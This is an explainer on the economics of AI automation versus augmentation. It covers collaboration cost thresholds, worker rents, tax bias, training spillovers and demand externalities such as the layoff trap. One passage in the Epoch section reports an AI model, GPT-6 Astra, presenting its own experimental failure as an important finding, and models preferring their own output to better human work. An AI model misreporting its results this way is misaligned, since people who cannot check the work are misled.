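Most tasks have some cases that are harder than others, so a firm can choose between automation and augmentation case by case. Fügener and colleagues tested their framework on data from an experiment in which people classified images with and without AI. The best division gave the easy images to the AI alone and the hard ones to people alone, and had them work together on images where they were about equally good. Part of the gain came from saving people's limited time by taking them off the easy images. The experiment took place on a screen rather than in a workplace, and the images had known answers, which most work doesn't.

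#### Customers who prefer a person

People can also add value that accuracy scores don't measure. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with a large German savings bank. Some customers got investment advice directly from an AI, and others got AI advice on which a banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, despite what the radiologists' results might suggest. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and this left them better off.

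But Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement made the advice more appealing to customers without convincing them that she had improved it. This benefits customers when the advice is good. If the advice had been bad, her presence would presumably have led more of them to follow it and lose money.

The AI was also older than the paper's 2026 journal publication suggests, because Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) were already presenting slides on the experiment in March 2023. Customers who have since spent several years using chatbots may need less reassurance than those in the experiment.

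### Is unreliable AI a better colleague than replacement?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI that makes mistakes is better suited to working with people than to replacing them. A simple calculation shows why this can be true. Suppose a person can do a job for $60, and AI can do it for almost nothing but sometimes fails. Checking the AI's work costs $15, and when the check finds a failure, the person does the job herself. If nobody checks, each failure costs the firm $300.

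| How often AI succeeds | Person alone | AI, with a person checking | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $60 | $63 | $240 |
| 65% | $60 | $36 | $105 |
| 90% | $60 | $21 | $30 |
| 98% | $60 | $16 | $6 |

In this example, collaboration costs least when the AI's success rate is between 25% and just under 94%. Below that range the AI's work is too poor to be worth checking, and above it the work is good enough not to need checking. The argument that people should work with AI because it is unreliable therefore holds within this range, but stops applying once AI improves beyond it.

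Where the band ends depends on how much a failure costs. If an unchecked mistake cost $10,000, as it easily could in aircraft maintenance, AI would have to succeed about 99.85% of the time before the airline could drop the check. If it cost $75 or less, checking every answer would never pay. Customer support failures often cost this little, because the customer complains and a person takes over, so the firm loses little more than it would have spent on an agent in the first place. This may explain why support moved toward automation early, while the AI was still making many mistakes. The firm doesn't count the customer's wasted time unless the customer leaves.

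The table also assumes that the person catches every failure. The radiologists did not, and people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking. Autor and Manyika illustrate this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The startled pilots had little recent practice in flying by hand, faced at least nineteen warnings and cautions, and put a flyable aircraft into a stall. Pilots who land with a heads-up display still fly the plane themselves, and airlines have found that these landings damage fewer tails and tires than automatic ones.

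Autor and Manyika argue that a tool that tries to replace an expert and fails will also be bad at helping her. CheXpert gave radiologists a probability and no reasons, so they could not find out why it disagreed with them. A firm that wants the benefits of collaboration has to buy a tool designed for collaboration, and can't just pair a person with a failed replacement. General-purpose chatbots are easier to question than CheXpert was, but they can give wrong answers confidently, and a novice may not notice.

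#### How unreliable is AI in late 2026?

Autor and Manyika predicted in August 2025 that AI would not be able to replace experts across their whole jobs for most of the next decade. The prediction already looks too cautious about AI's abilities on some tasks, but evidence from late 2026 still mostly supports it for whole jobs.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested how well models could do its employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

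Only an expert would have spotted some of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who couldn't follow the experiment would have read a plausible report with a false conclusion.

By November, Epoch had tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any firm that wants AI to check the work as well.

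Results on freelance work are similar, but AI is improving faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, where human judges compare AI's work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8. The professional's work is still better on about five projects in six, but the share that AI can handle alone has grown about sixfold.

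A task can stop benefiting from human-AI collaboration quite suddenly. If an AI meets 90% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest, but a slightly better AI may need no help. Epoch had to remove making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work because the charts became good enough, not because anyone there decided that automation was better than augmentation in general.

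As AI gets faster, keeping a person involved also holds it back more. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites the study of Anthropic's own workforce, in which an agent working with an employee spends about 80% of the session waiting for the person to answer. Without these waits, the agent could finish the same work in about a fifth of the time. The wait is worth it when the employee's answers prevent expensive mistakes, but otherwise the firm has a strong reason to stop asking.

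## Why might a firm automate when society would gain more from augmentation?

When a firm stops paying people to check AI's work, others often lose less than the firm gains. But sometimes the saving comes at a worker's expense or depends on a tax rule, and then the most profitable choice can leave society poorer overall. Economists have suggested several ways this can happen within a single firm, apart from the incentives of AI developers and the losses that firms impose on one another through demand. Some of these causes favor automation over augmentation, while others make firms invest too little in both.

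### Pay above what workers could earn elsewhere

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 a day, and she could produce and earn $70 a day in her next-best job. The extra $30 is a worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. If a machine can do her work for $85 a day, the firm saves $15 by buying it, but she loses $30. Together they are $15 worse off, because society uses $85 worth of machinery to free up a worker who produces only $70 elsewhere.

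| Machine's cost per day | Firm's gain from automating | Worker's loss | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $30 | +$10 |
| $85 | $15 | $30 | −$15 |
| $105 | None, so the firm keeps her | $0 | $0 |

The firm's interest and society's conflict only when the machine costs between $70 and $100. The larger the rent, the wider that range.

Rents also influence which jobs firms automate. If three workers could each produce $70 elsewhere but earn $70, $80 and $100, a firm would use an $85 machine to replace only the one who earns $100. Automation therefore tends to eliminate the jobs with the largest rents, even if machines could do all of them equally well. Economists call the resulting loss rent dissipation.

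Getting rid of overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. A firm that has to pay $100 hires only as long as each additional worker adds at least $100 of value. The same people would add only $70 elsewhere, so society would gain from more of the $100 jobs.

Extra pay is not always a rent. If the $30 compensates the worker for danger, she loses nothing by moving to a safer job at $70, and the $85 machine makes society $15 better off. Rents can arise when firms pay extra to motivate workers they can't easily supervise, when unions bargain for higher wages, or when licensing rules keep competitors out.

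#### How large were the rents that automation removed?

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. They used the same 500 groups of workers as *Tasks at work* and again estimated the share of tasks each group lost to automation.

They first looked at wages within each group. Automation lowers wages across a group by reducing demand for its labor, and workers in high-rent jobs also lose their rents. If firms target high-rent jobs, the better-paid members of a group should lose more, and they did. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages fell relative to other groups by about 16% between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th. Wages at the very top fell about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not do some of the best-paid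 jobs.

They then checked whether people had moved out of jobs that seemed to pay rents. Such jobs pay more than others do for similar workers, people laid off from them take larger pay cuts, and people rarely quit them. By each measure, groups that lost more tasks to automation had moved further away from high-rent jobs. The estimated rent in automated jobs ranged from 19% to about 45% of what the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%. Adjusting for working conditions, using a 1977 survey, lowered the estimates only slightly.

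The table shows why a rent of this size matters so much. It takes a worker who could earn $100 elsewhere and applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%.

| Rent | Wage | Firm saves 30% of the wage | Worker loses | Share of the saving that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 | $36 | $20 | 56% |
| 35% | $135 | $40.50 | $35 | 86% |
| 50% | $150 | $45 | $50 | More than all of it |

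The full model, which also follows displaced workers into other groups' jobs, gives similar results. Automation's cost savings raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but rent dissipation offset 2.7 points, or 90%, of that gain. With a rent of 20%, the loss would be 60% of the gain, and with a rent of 50%, automation would have lowered productivity. When the model leaves out rents, the estimated rise in the average real wage from automation is about 4.5%, close to the figure in *Tasks at work*. When it includes them, the estimated rise is only 0.5%, and the wages of men without a college degree fall by 8%.

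The 30% saving again comes from industrial robots. If the true saving were 50%, a rent of 35% would offset only about half of the gain. The study also provides little evidence about AI because its data end in 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo find tentative evidence that rent dissipation weakened over time, as would be expected if firms automated the highest-rent tasks first. But AI may make it possible to automate a new set of well-paid jobs.

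The study appeared in print in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. In an article by MIT Economics, Acemoglu suggests that this targeting may help explain why American productivity growth has been disappointing. If so, it explains only a small part, because a loss of 2.7 points over 36 years is less than a tenth of a point a year, and total productivity rose by 30% over the period.

#### Why doesn't the worker accept less?

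The worker in the example would rather earn $84 a day than move to a $70 job, and the firm would rather pay her $84 than spend $85 on the machine. If they could agree on that wage, she would keep her job and society would avoid the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result depends on pay not adjusting fully. They treat rents as fixed, which is plausible if a national union contract sets the wage or if the firm needs to pay $100 to keep people working hard. It is less plausible for a worker who negotiates her own salary. The evidence that automation moved people out of high-rent jobs suggests that pay often did not adjust enough to keep them there.

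The government could correct the firm's choice by taxing the machine or subsidizing the job by a little more than $15 a day. But officials would have to know what each worker could produce elsewhere, and employers and workers would have reasons to mislead them. Weakening the source of the rent, for example by loosening licensing rules, would also remove the incentive to automate, but the worker would lose her $30 anyway.

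Rents favor automation specifically, because a tool that makes workers faster at tasks they already do does not push them out of high-rent jobs, and neither does a better machine for a task that is already automated. Rents can also make a firm less willing to buy tools that make its workers harder to replace, because those workers could then demand more. Acemoglu and colleagues, in the pro-worker paper, add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it, and that managers and shareholders can gain even if total output falls, as long as their share grows enough.

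### Taxes on people and taxes on machines

Taxes can cause the same kind of mistake even when workers earn no rents. Suppose labor for a task costs $100 before a 25% tax, and a machine costs $115 before a 5% tax.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $100 | $115 |
| Tax | $25 | $5.75 |
| What the firm pays | $125 | $120.75 |

The firm picks the machine and saves $4.25, but the government collects $19.25 less, so together they lose $15, which is how much more the machine costs before tax. If both tax rates were the same, whatever the rate, the firm would choose the worker.

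Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective US tax on labor is 25.5% of what an employer pays. This combines payroll taxes, income tax and a small allowance for benefits, such as health insurance, that workers value at less than they cost. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they take a job. The effective tax on the returns from equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Using the 25.5% rate for labor, the gap between the two taxes therefore grew from about 5 percentage points to about 20.

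About half of the fall in capital taxes up to the 2010s came from more generous depreciation rules. Normally, a firm deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profits over several years, but under full expensing it deducts everything in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the firm gets its tax saving sooner. For a $100 machine that a firm would otherwise deduct in five equal yearly parts, full expensing is worth about $1.55 at a 21% tax rate and 4% interest.

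#### What the 2025 law changed

The 2017 law allowed full expensing only for a few years, but the 2025 reconciliation act, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, restored it for equipment and other short-lived assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) notes that the 2017 cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% was already permanent. The two main rules behind the 5% estimate are therefore both in force, and the gap is probably back to about 20 points. The act also extended income tax cuts, which keeps the tax on labor lower than if they had expired.

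The return of full expensing has probably not changed many decisions about automation, though. The capital tax applies only to a machine's return after depreciation, and that return is a small part of the machine's yearly cost. In the tax study, software loses 23.4% of its value a year and investors expect a return of a little over 4%. At those rates, cutting the tax from 10% to 5% lowers the yearly cost of software by only about 1%. A company that pays for AI by usage can deduct the bill immediately with or without full expensing, so expensing matters more to the data center's owner.

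Full expensing, which lets firms deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it, can be seen as equal treatment, since firms deduct wages in the year they pay them. On this view, most of the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on capital comes from payroll and income taxes on labor, not from tax breaks for equipment.

#### Equalizing the rates

In the pro-worker paper, Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing the hiring and training of workers at the same rate as investment in equipment or software. The earlier tax study went further and calculated that the best rates would be 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital. Switching to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, because most of the extra output would compensate people for working more.

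If such a reform is politically impossible, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an automation tax. Unlike a tax on all robots, it would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. With a 10.15% tax, a firm would automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.14%. The tax would stop only automation that barely saves money, so the harm would be small compared with the benefit to workers who kept their jobs.

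Economists who discussed the study disagreed with its numbers more than its logic. The best tax rates depend on how much people change their behavior in response. If a capital tax makes investors save less or move their money abroad, it does more harm than a tax on workers who would work just as much anyway. The study assumes that capital responds about as strongly as labor, with an elasticity of 0.65. In comments published with the paper, Eric Zwick, an economist who studies business taxes, cited estimates of 6 to 14. Robert Hall said that if the supply of capital responded without limit, the best capital tax would be about 10%, roughly the actual rate before 2017, rather than 27%.

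In the example, too, if workers respond to the 25% tax by accepting lower take-home pay, the firm's labor cost stays at $100 and the bias toward automation disappears.

Lawrence Katz doubted that tax officials could identify which investments replace workers in which tasks. Zwick expected companies to relabel their spending, as they already do to qualify for faster depreciation. Olivier Blanchard wanted direct evidence, which the study does not provide, that tax differences lead countries or industries to automate more.

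Evidence on how earlier depreciation breaks affected workers is mixed. According to Zwick, firms that used the breaks to buy more equipment also increased their wage bill, and employment in the places most affected stayed level or rose. One study he cites found that these firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports expensing, also says expensing helps businesses grow and hire. If these accounts are right, cheaper equipment seems to have led to both automation and growth.

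The tax gap favors any method that uses more machinery and less labor. Low taxes on software lower the price of the Automator and the Assistant from the aircraft example equally, but an airline that uses the Assistant keeps paying labor taxes on certified mechanics, including for the hours they spend in training. The bias toward automation therefore comes mostly from the high tax on labor, and cutting that tax would be a more direct remedy than taxing AI.

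### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker may eventually benefit from automation and still be worse off because it came too quickly. Suppose automation lowers a clerk's pay by $10,000 this year, while she retrains, and raises it by $11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's gain is worth $10,476 today. If she could borrow at that rate to cover this year's bills, she would be $476 better off. But banks rarely lend to people who have just lost their jobs, so she may have to use a credit card at 30%. At that rate the gain is worth only $8,462 today, and she is $1,538 worse off.

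The firm bases its decision on its own 5% rate and ignores the clerk's. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms therefore automate too fast when displaced workers retrain slowly and cannot borrow. Slower automation can be more efficient even if the government cares no more about workers than about owners. A firm is almost indifferent between buying its last few machines now and buying them next year, so a delay would cost it little and would spare the clerk a loss that she has no cheap way to cover.

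In this example, automation is too fast for anyone who pays more than 10% to borrow. How much slower it should be depends on how long retraining takes, how much people have saved and how generous unemployment benefits are, so no single number will suit every country.

Instead of slowing automation, the government could lend to displaced workers or insure them. If such programs worked perfectly, slowing automation would bring no further benefit. In practice, benefits usually replace only part of a lost wage, and few governments lend against future earnings. But a tax meant to slow automation could easily become permanent and block machines that everybody would eventually want.

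Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, also models workers who cannot insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. In his pessimistic scenario, automation makes it harder to move into skilled work, wears out existing capital faster and benefits a small group of owners. Consumption and the capital stock end up lower than they would without automation. With larger productivity gains and broader ownership, both end up higher. Even in the pessimistic scenario, consumption rises if AI helps people move up into skilled jobs. A rough comparison with current data puts the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios.

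Bayraktar compares long-run outcomes, and his results depend heavily on whether displaced workers can retrain. He does not claim that firms automate inefficiently.

Borrowing limits cause any change that displaces workers, including moving jobs abroad, to happen too fast. They do not apply to augmentation that leaves people in their jobs, so they favor automation. But this argument concerns only the speed of automation, and a firm that automated more slowly might well end up automating just as much.

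### Training that benefits someone else

Augmentation often requires training, and a trained worker can leave. Suppose an airline can spend $20,000 to train a mechanic to diagnose rare faults with an AI assistant. The training would make her worth $10,000 more per year for five years, a net gain of $30,000. But the skill is just as useful to other airlines, and after a year one of them would offer her $10,000 more per year. Her employer would have to match the offer or lose her. Either way it would recover only $10,000 of the $20,000, so it doesn't train her.

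An airline that trains its staff to work with AI may lose them to a competitor, a risk it avoids by buying software to do the work instead. This risk arises only when the skills are useful at other firms, and knowing how to work with a widely used AI model is useful at many of them.

The standard answer, which the economist Gary Becker gave in the 1960s, is that the worker should pay for general skills because she gets the benefit, usually by accepting lower pay while she learns. The mechanic could take a $20,000 pay cut for a year and earn $50,000 more over the next five. This works if she has savings or can borrow, and if she trusts the skill to keep its value. AI changes so quickly that workers may lack that trust more often than they used to.

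#### The missing experts

Junior work is often training that customers pay for. Suppose a law firm pays a junior lawyer $80,000 a year to draft contracts, and software could do it for $50,000. After three years of drafting, she will be an expert, and her expertise will be worth $150,000 over the rest of her career. The firm expects to keep a third of that before she leaves or gets a raise. It therefore gains by automating, because it saves $90,000 over the three years and gives up only $50,000, but society loses expertise worth $150,000.

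| | Firm | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of using a junior for three years | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| Value of her later expertise | +$50,000 | +$150,000 |
| Total | −$40,000 | +$60,000 |

When a law firm buys software instead of training a junior lawyer, neither the firm nor the developer bears the loss of the expert that lawyer might have become. If enough firms do the same, they will all struggle to find experienced lawyers in ten years.

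US payroll data and work histories show a fall in junior hiring, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the economy is losing valuable training. A shortage of experts would take years to appear, and may never appear if AI also learns to do the experts' work, although Epoch AI's recent tests suggest it can't do so yet. AI can also replace some of the training, as the assistant did for new customer-support agents. A law firm could perhaps train a junior in one year instead of three, which would make hiring her worthwhile.

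Governments could subsidize training or junior jobs, or collect a levy from every firm in an industry and pay it to those that train workers. Current taxes make the problem worse. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a high tax on labor does more damage than in their main estimates if people choose how much to invest in their skills, because the tax also lowers the reward for learning.

When companies train AI on their best employees' work, people also have less reason to become experts or to share what they know, because the company can copy their skill. In the pro-worker paper, Acemoglu and colleagues propose laws that would give workers more control over how employers use their expertise, but they do not work out how a court would separate a clerk's own expertise from what her employer taught her.

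Firms invest too little in people's skills, with or without AI, because rivals can poach the workers they train. Poaching favors automation because it makes augmentation less profitable and leaves the return on automation software unchanged. The bias is stronger for tools that require more training, so it is small for a chatbot that a worker can learn in an afternoon.

### Replacing a task is easier to test

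Brynjolfsson argues that automation appeals to managers partly because it is simple. A firm can use a machine for a single task and leave everything around it unchanged. It can then run an A/B test, splitting the work between the machine and people, and compare the costs within weeks. Labor is the largest item in most companies' budgets, and a firm can cut costs without persuading new customers. Many investors also prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

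An insurance company might have to choose between two AI projects. It can automate data entry for claims, which a short test shows will save $4 million, or it can redesign claims adjusters' work around AI so that they spend their time on complicated cases and on customers who might leave. The redesign has an even chance of earning $12 million or nothing, so it is worth $6 million on average. Its benefits would take a year or more to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of prices and advertising. A shareholder who owns many companies would want the redesign, but a manager who has to justify the budget in December will probably choose the automation.

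But the difficulty of redesigning work is not in itself a market failure. If a redesign takes two years and half the staff hate it, those are real drawbacks, and a firm that avoids them may be making the right choice for society too. Firms are biased toward automation only if managers ignore benefits they can't easily measure, or if competitors can copy a successful redesign for free. Both are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools an informal assessment. Anthropic's company interviews suggest that some managers attempt such redesigns.

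If firms automate too much because its gains are easier to measure, better measurement should help. A firm could judge AI projects on customer retention and new products as well as cost per task, and could allow enough time for a redesign to show results. Government help is harder to justify unless competitors learn from each redesign.

This cause favors replacing single tasks more than automation in general, because automating a whole process also requires a firm to reorganize work and is just as hard to test in advance as augmentation. Firms will probably end up with a lot of so-so automation, because the projects that are easiest to measure may save little.

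### Reasons firms may automate too little

Other forces work in the opposite direction, and the most general is probably customers' gains. Suppose a firm sells 40 simple wills a week at $100 each, and each takes $80 of staff time. Software costing $1,200 a week would cut the staff time to $60 per will. The most profitable price would then be $90, and the firm would sell 60 wills a week.

| Per week | Without software | With software |
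|---|---|---|
| Profit before paying for the software | $800 | $1,800 |
| Cost of the software | $0 | $1,200 |
| Firm's profit | $800 | $600 |
| Customers' gain from the lower price | $0 | $500 |

The firm keeps its old method because switching would cost it $200 a week, even though customers would gain $500. If the staff it would no longer need could find equally good jobs elsewhere, society loses $300 a week.

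But customers' gains make firms invest too little in automation as well as augmentation. If the software saved the same amount of staff time by helping people work faster instead of replacing them, the table would be the same. Firms may underinvest more in augmentation if Brynjolfsson is right that it leads to new products, since the customers of a new product often gain a lot that its seller can't collect.

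#### Liability and job protection

Legal liability can discourage automation. Suppose software makes a harmful mistake in 2% of cases and a doctor in 3%, and each mistake costs the patient $10,000. The software then causes an expected $200 of harm per case, and the doctor $300. If courts make the hospital pay for all of the software's mistakes but only a third of the doctor's, the hospital expects to pay $200 per case with the software and $100 with the doctor. It keeps the doctor, although patients would be safer with the software. It might also have a doctor approve the software's answers just to limit its liability, which would look like augmentation even if she didn't improve them.

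Liability law that treats people and software equally would not distort the choice between automation and augmentation, because firms ought to count the harm they cause. If the law is more lenient toward software, firms automate too much.

Job protection can discourage automation that benefits society as well as automation that doesn't. If the firm in the first example had to compensate the displaced worker for the $30 a day she loses, it would buy the machine only if it cost less than $70, which is also when the purchase benefits society. But suppose the worker could earn the full $100 elsewhere. She loses nothing by leaving, so a machine that costs $85 saves society $15, yet the same $30 payment would stop the firm from buying it. Job protection also discourages automation mainly at firms that already have workers. A new firm that expects to pay for every dismissal has a reason to buy machines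 from the start instead of hiring.

Licensing rules create rents, which encourage firms to automate, but they may also bar software or unlicensed people from doing the work.

#### Adoption costs and spillovers

The costs of installing AI, cleaning up data and correcting early mistakes fall on society as well as the firm, so they don't make the firm's choice wrong for society. But competitors can copy what a firm pays to learn, so firms may experiment too little with both automation and augmentation. Firms that can't borrow also miss profitable investments. Zwick criticized the tax study for assuming problems in the labor market but none in the capital market. Difficulty borrowing probably reduces investment in training more than in equipment, though, because a bank can seize a machine if the firm doesn't repay, but not a mechanic's skills.

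Katz made a similar point about self-driving trucks. A single haulage company might save little by replacing its drivers, and the proposed automation tax might deter it from doing so. But if enough companies switched, governments and firms might build new highways and depots around the trucks, and producers could sell fresh food in places that are now too far away. That could create jobs in local delivery and logistics. No company would consider those benefits when deciding whether to switch, and a tax official would class the trucks as so-so automation.

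Katz cites French research that found automation raised employment, even among less-skilled workers, in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. A factory that loses customers to a more automated competitor abroad also cuts jobs. In those industries, a tax on automation that looks efficient for a closed economy could destroy the jobs it was meant to save.

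## Can competition push firms to automate more than is good for them?

When a company replaces staff with AI, the people it dismisses spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. The company keeps all the savings in wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales. If every company does this, each may end up with lower profits than if they had all automated less. Economists call this a demand externality. Even a government that cared only about profits would want less automation in this case, whereas Beraja and Zorzi's argument about displaced workers who cannot borrow depends on harm to workers.

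Two models from 2026 formalize this idea. The economy has one possible outcome in one model and two in the other, so the models imply different remedies.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms. Each firm has a fixed number of positions, and a position produces one unit of output whether a person or AI fills it. The firm decides what share of its positions to automate, and three amounts drive the decision:

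- *s* is the cost saving per automated task. If the wage is 100 and AI costs 30, *s* is 70.
- *l* is the demand that the industry loses per displaced worker. Suppose she replaces 30% of her pay through a new job or benefits, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. She is 70 poorer and spends 35 less, so *l* is 35.
- *k* is the integration friction, which measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Fitting AI to the next task costs *k* times the share already automated. If *k* is 140, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate, and the task at the 25% mark costs 35.

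Suppose the industry has four firms. They share its sales equally, so a firm that displaces a worker loses only a quarter of the 35, or 8.75. It keeps automating until integrating the next task costs as much as it gains from the task:

competitive rate = (*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k* = (70 − 8.75) / 140 = 43.75%

If the four firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales:

joint rate = (*s* − *l*) / *k* = (70 − 35) / 140 = 25%

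Compared with no automation, each firm gains (*s* − *l*) × rate − (*k*/2) × rate² per position. That comes to about 4.4 at the joint rate but only 1.9 at the competitive rate. Every firm would be better off if all of them held back, but none has a reason to do so. The table shows one firm's gain per position:

| This firm automates | The other three automate 25% | The other three automate 43.75% |
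|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| 43.75% | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Each firm earns more by automating 43.75% whatever the others do, so firms do so even though they can all foresee the result. Workers' average income, including the lost income that displaced workers replace, also falls, from 82.5 at the joint rate to 69.4 at the competitive rate.

A monopolist avoids this problem because it has no rivals to share the lost sales, so it loses the full 35 for each displaced worker and stops at 25%. Two firms would each automate 37.5%, and a very large number of firms would automate 50%, leaving them with no gain. In this model, competition makes each firm less concerned about the customers they share, although competition usually makes firms more efficient.

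Cheaper AI doesn't change the gap between the competitive and joint rates. If the cost of AI fell from 30 to 16, the competitive rate would rise to 53.75% and the joint rate to 35%, still 18.75 points apart. AI that produces more per task does widen the gap. Suppose an automated position produces 10% more than a person, and each position's output sold for 110 before automation. Each firm then has a second reason to automate, to take sales from its rivals, and the competitive rate rises to about 48.5%. But all four firms do this, so none gains market share. The joint rate stays at 25%, and the gain per position falls from 1.9 to about 0.5. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. They concede that buyers get more goods for their money, which their measure of the loss leaves out.

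### Why a tax works in this model and a basic income does not

A firm stops automating when the next task is no longer profitable to automate, so a policy changes how much it automates only by changing what that task is worth to the firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm a decision does to others. With four firms, three-quarters of the lost demand falls on rivals, so the tax is 26.25 per automated task. The competitive automation rate becomes (70 − 26.25 − 8.75) / 140, which is 25%.

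Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. The tax raises about 6.6 per position, more than the 4.4 that firms gain from holding back together. If the government returned the revenue to firms as a lump sum, each would keep the full 4.4. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think spending it on displaced workers is more natural. Firms would then recover only what those workers spend in the industry, so their gain would be about 1, less than the 1.9 they had without the tax. They would therefore have good reason to lobby against the tax, even though it corrects a mistake they are all making.

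A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand whatever firms do. If it raised sales by 5 per position, every number in the table would rise by 5, and automating 43.75% would still be the better choice in both columns. A basic income might make the problem worse, because higher profits would attract new firms, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the demand lost to its own automation.

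A payment only to people who lose their jobs is different because it reduces *l*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every kind of basic income. In a September 2026 essay, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens accepts the automation tax but disputes their treatment of basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay or a dividend for displaced workers. In the model, the dividend would help because it goes to the people whose spending fell.

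A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. Taking a fifth of every number in the table doesn't change which number is larger. A higher tax on software and equipment could work because it raises the cost of each automated task. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) recommends bringing that tax into line with the tax on labor.

Firms can't easily solve the problem by agreement either, because a firm that breaks the agreement gains 6.8 instead of 4.4, and its rivals can't see how much of its work it has automated. If three of the four firms made a binding agreement, each would automate 31.25% of its work, while the fourth would stay at 43.75%.

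Other remedies narrow the gap without closing it. If workers received all of the industry's profits, the competitive rate would fall only to 40%. If retraining let displaced workers recover 65% of their pay instead of 30%, the gap would halve to about 9.4 percentage points.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have slightly softened their claim for the tax. The list of remedies in their March 2026 abstract ended with "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can", but the version that Ganz (2026) quoted in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* omits "only". Ganz argued that their model restates Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into undermining themselves.

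### The reverse big push

Firms in the layoff trap choose between people without AI and AI without people, so the model has no augmentation in it. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each can keep a full team working with AI, which is augmentation, or let AI take over part of the team's work. A team does better work, so the firm can charge more, but it has to pay the team even when business is slow. AI fees rise and fall with the number of jobs. A firm keeps its team if:

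extra margin × market size > payroll saved by automating

Suppose a full team costs $100,000 a month and AI could replace half of it, saving $50,000. With the full team, the firm charges $500 for a job that uses $100 of AI. Without the full team, it can charge only $250 for a job that uses the same amount. AI fees therefore take 20% of sales with the full team and 40% without it, a difference of 20% of sales. Keeping the full team pays if monthly sales exceed $250,000, because 20% of that is $50,000.

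Sales depend partly on what other firms do, because their employees are customers. Say that clients from outside the region spend $220,000 a month at each firm, workers spend 40% of their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of 220 + 40, or 260 (in thousands). If every firm automates, each has 220 + 20, or 240. One firm's monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, is then:

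| This firm | All others keep teams (sales of 260) | All others automate (sales of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its team | 108 | 92 |
| Automates | 106 | 94 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so both outcomes can last. A firm that automates while the others keep their teams earns 2 less, and so does a firm that rebuilds its team when all have automated. But every firm earns 108 if all keep their teams and only 94 if all automate. When all firms automate, their market shrinks, and the smaller market makes automating each firm's best choice.

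The name refers to the "big push", an older theory of industrialization in which factories that pay good wages create customers for one another, so building them is profitable only if many open at once. Banerjee and Wang describe this process in reverse.

#### Expectations and the tipping point

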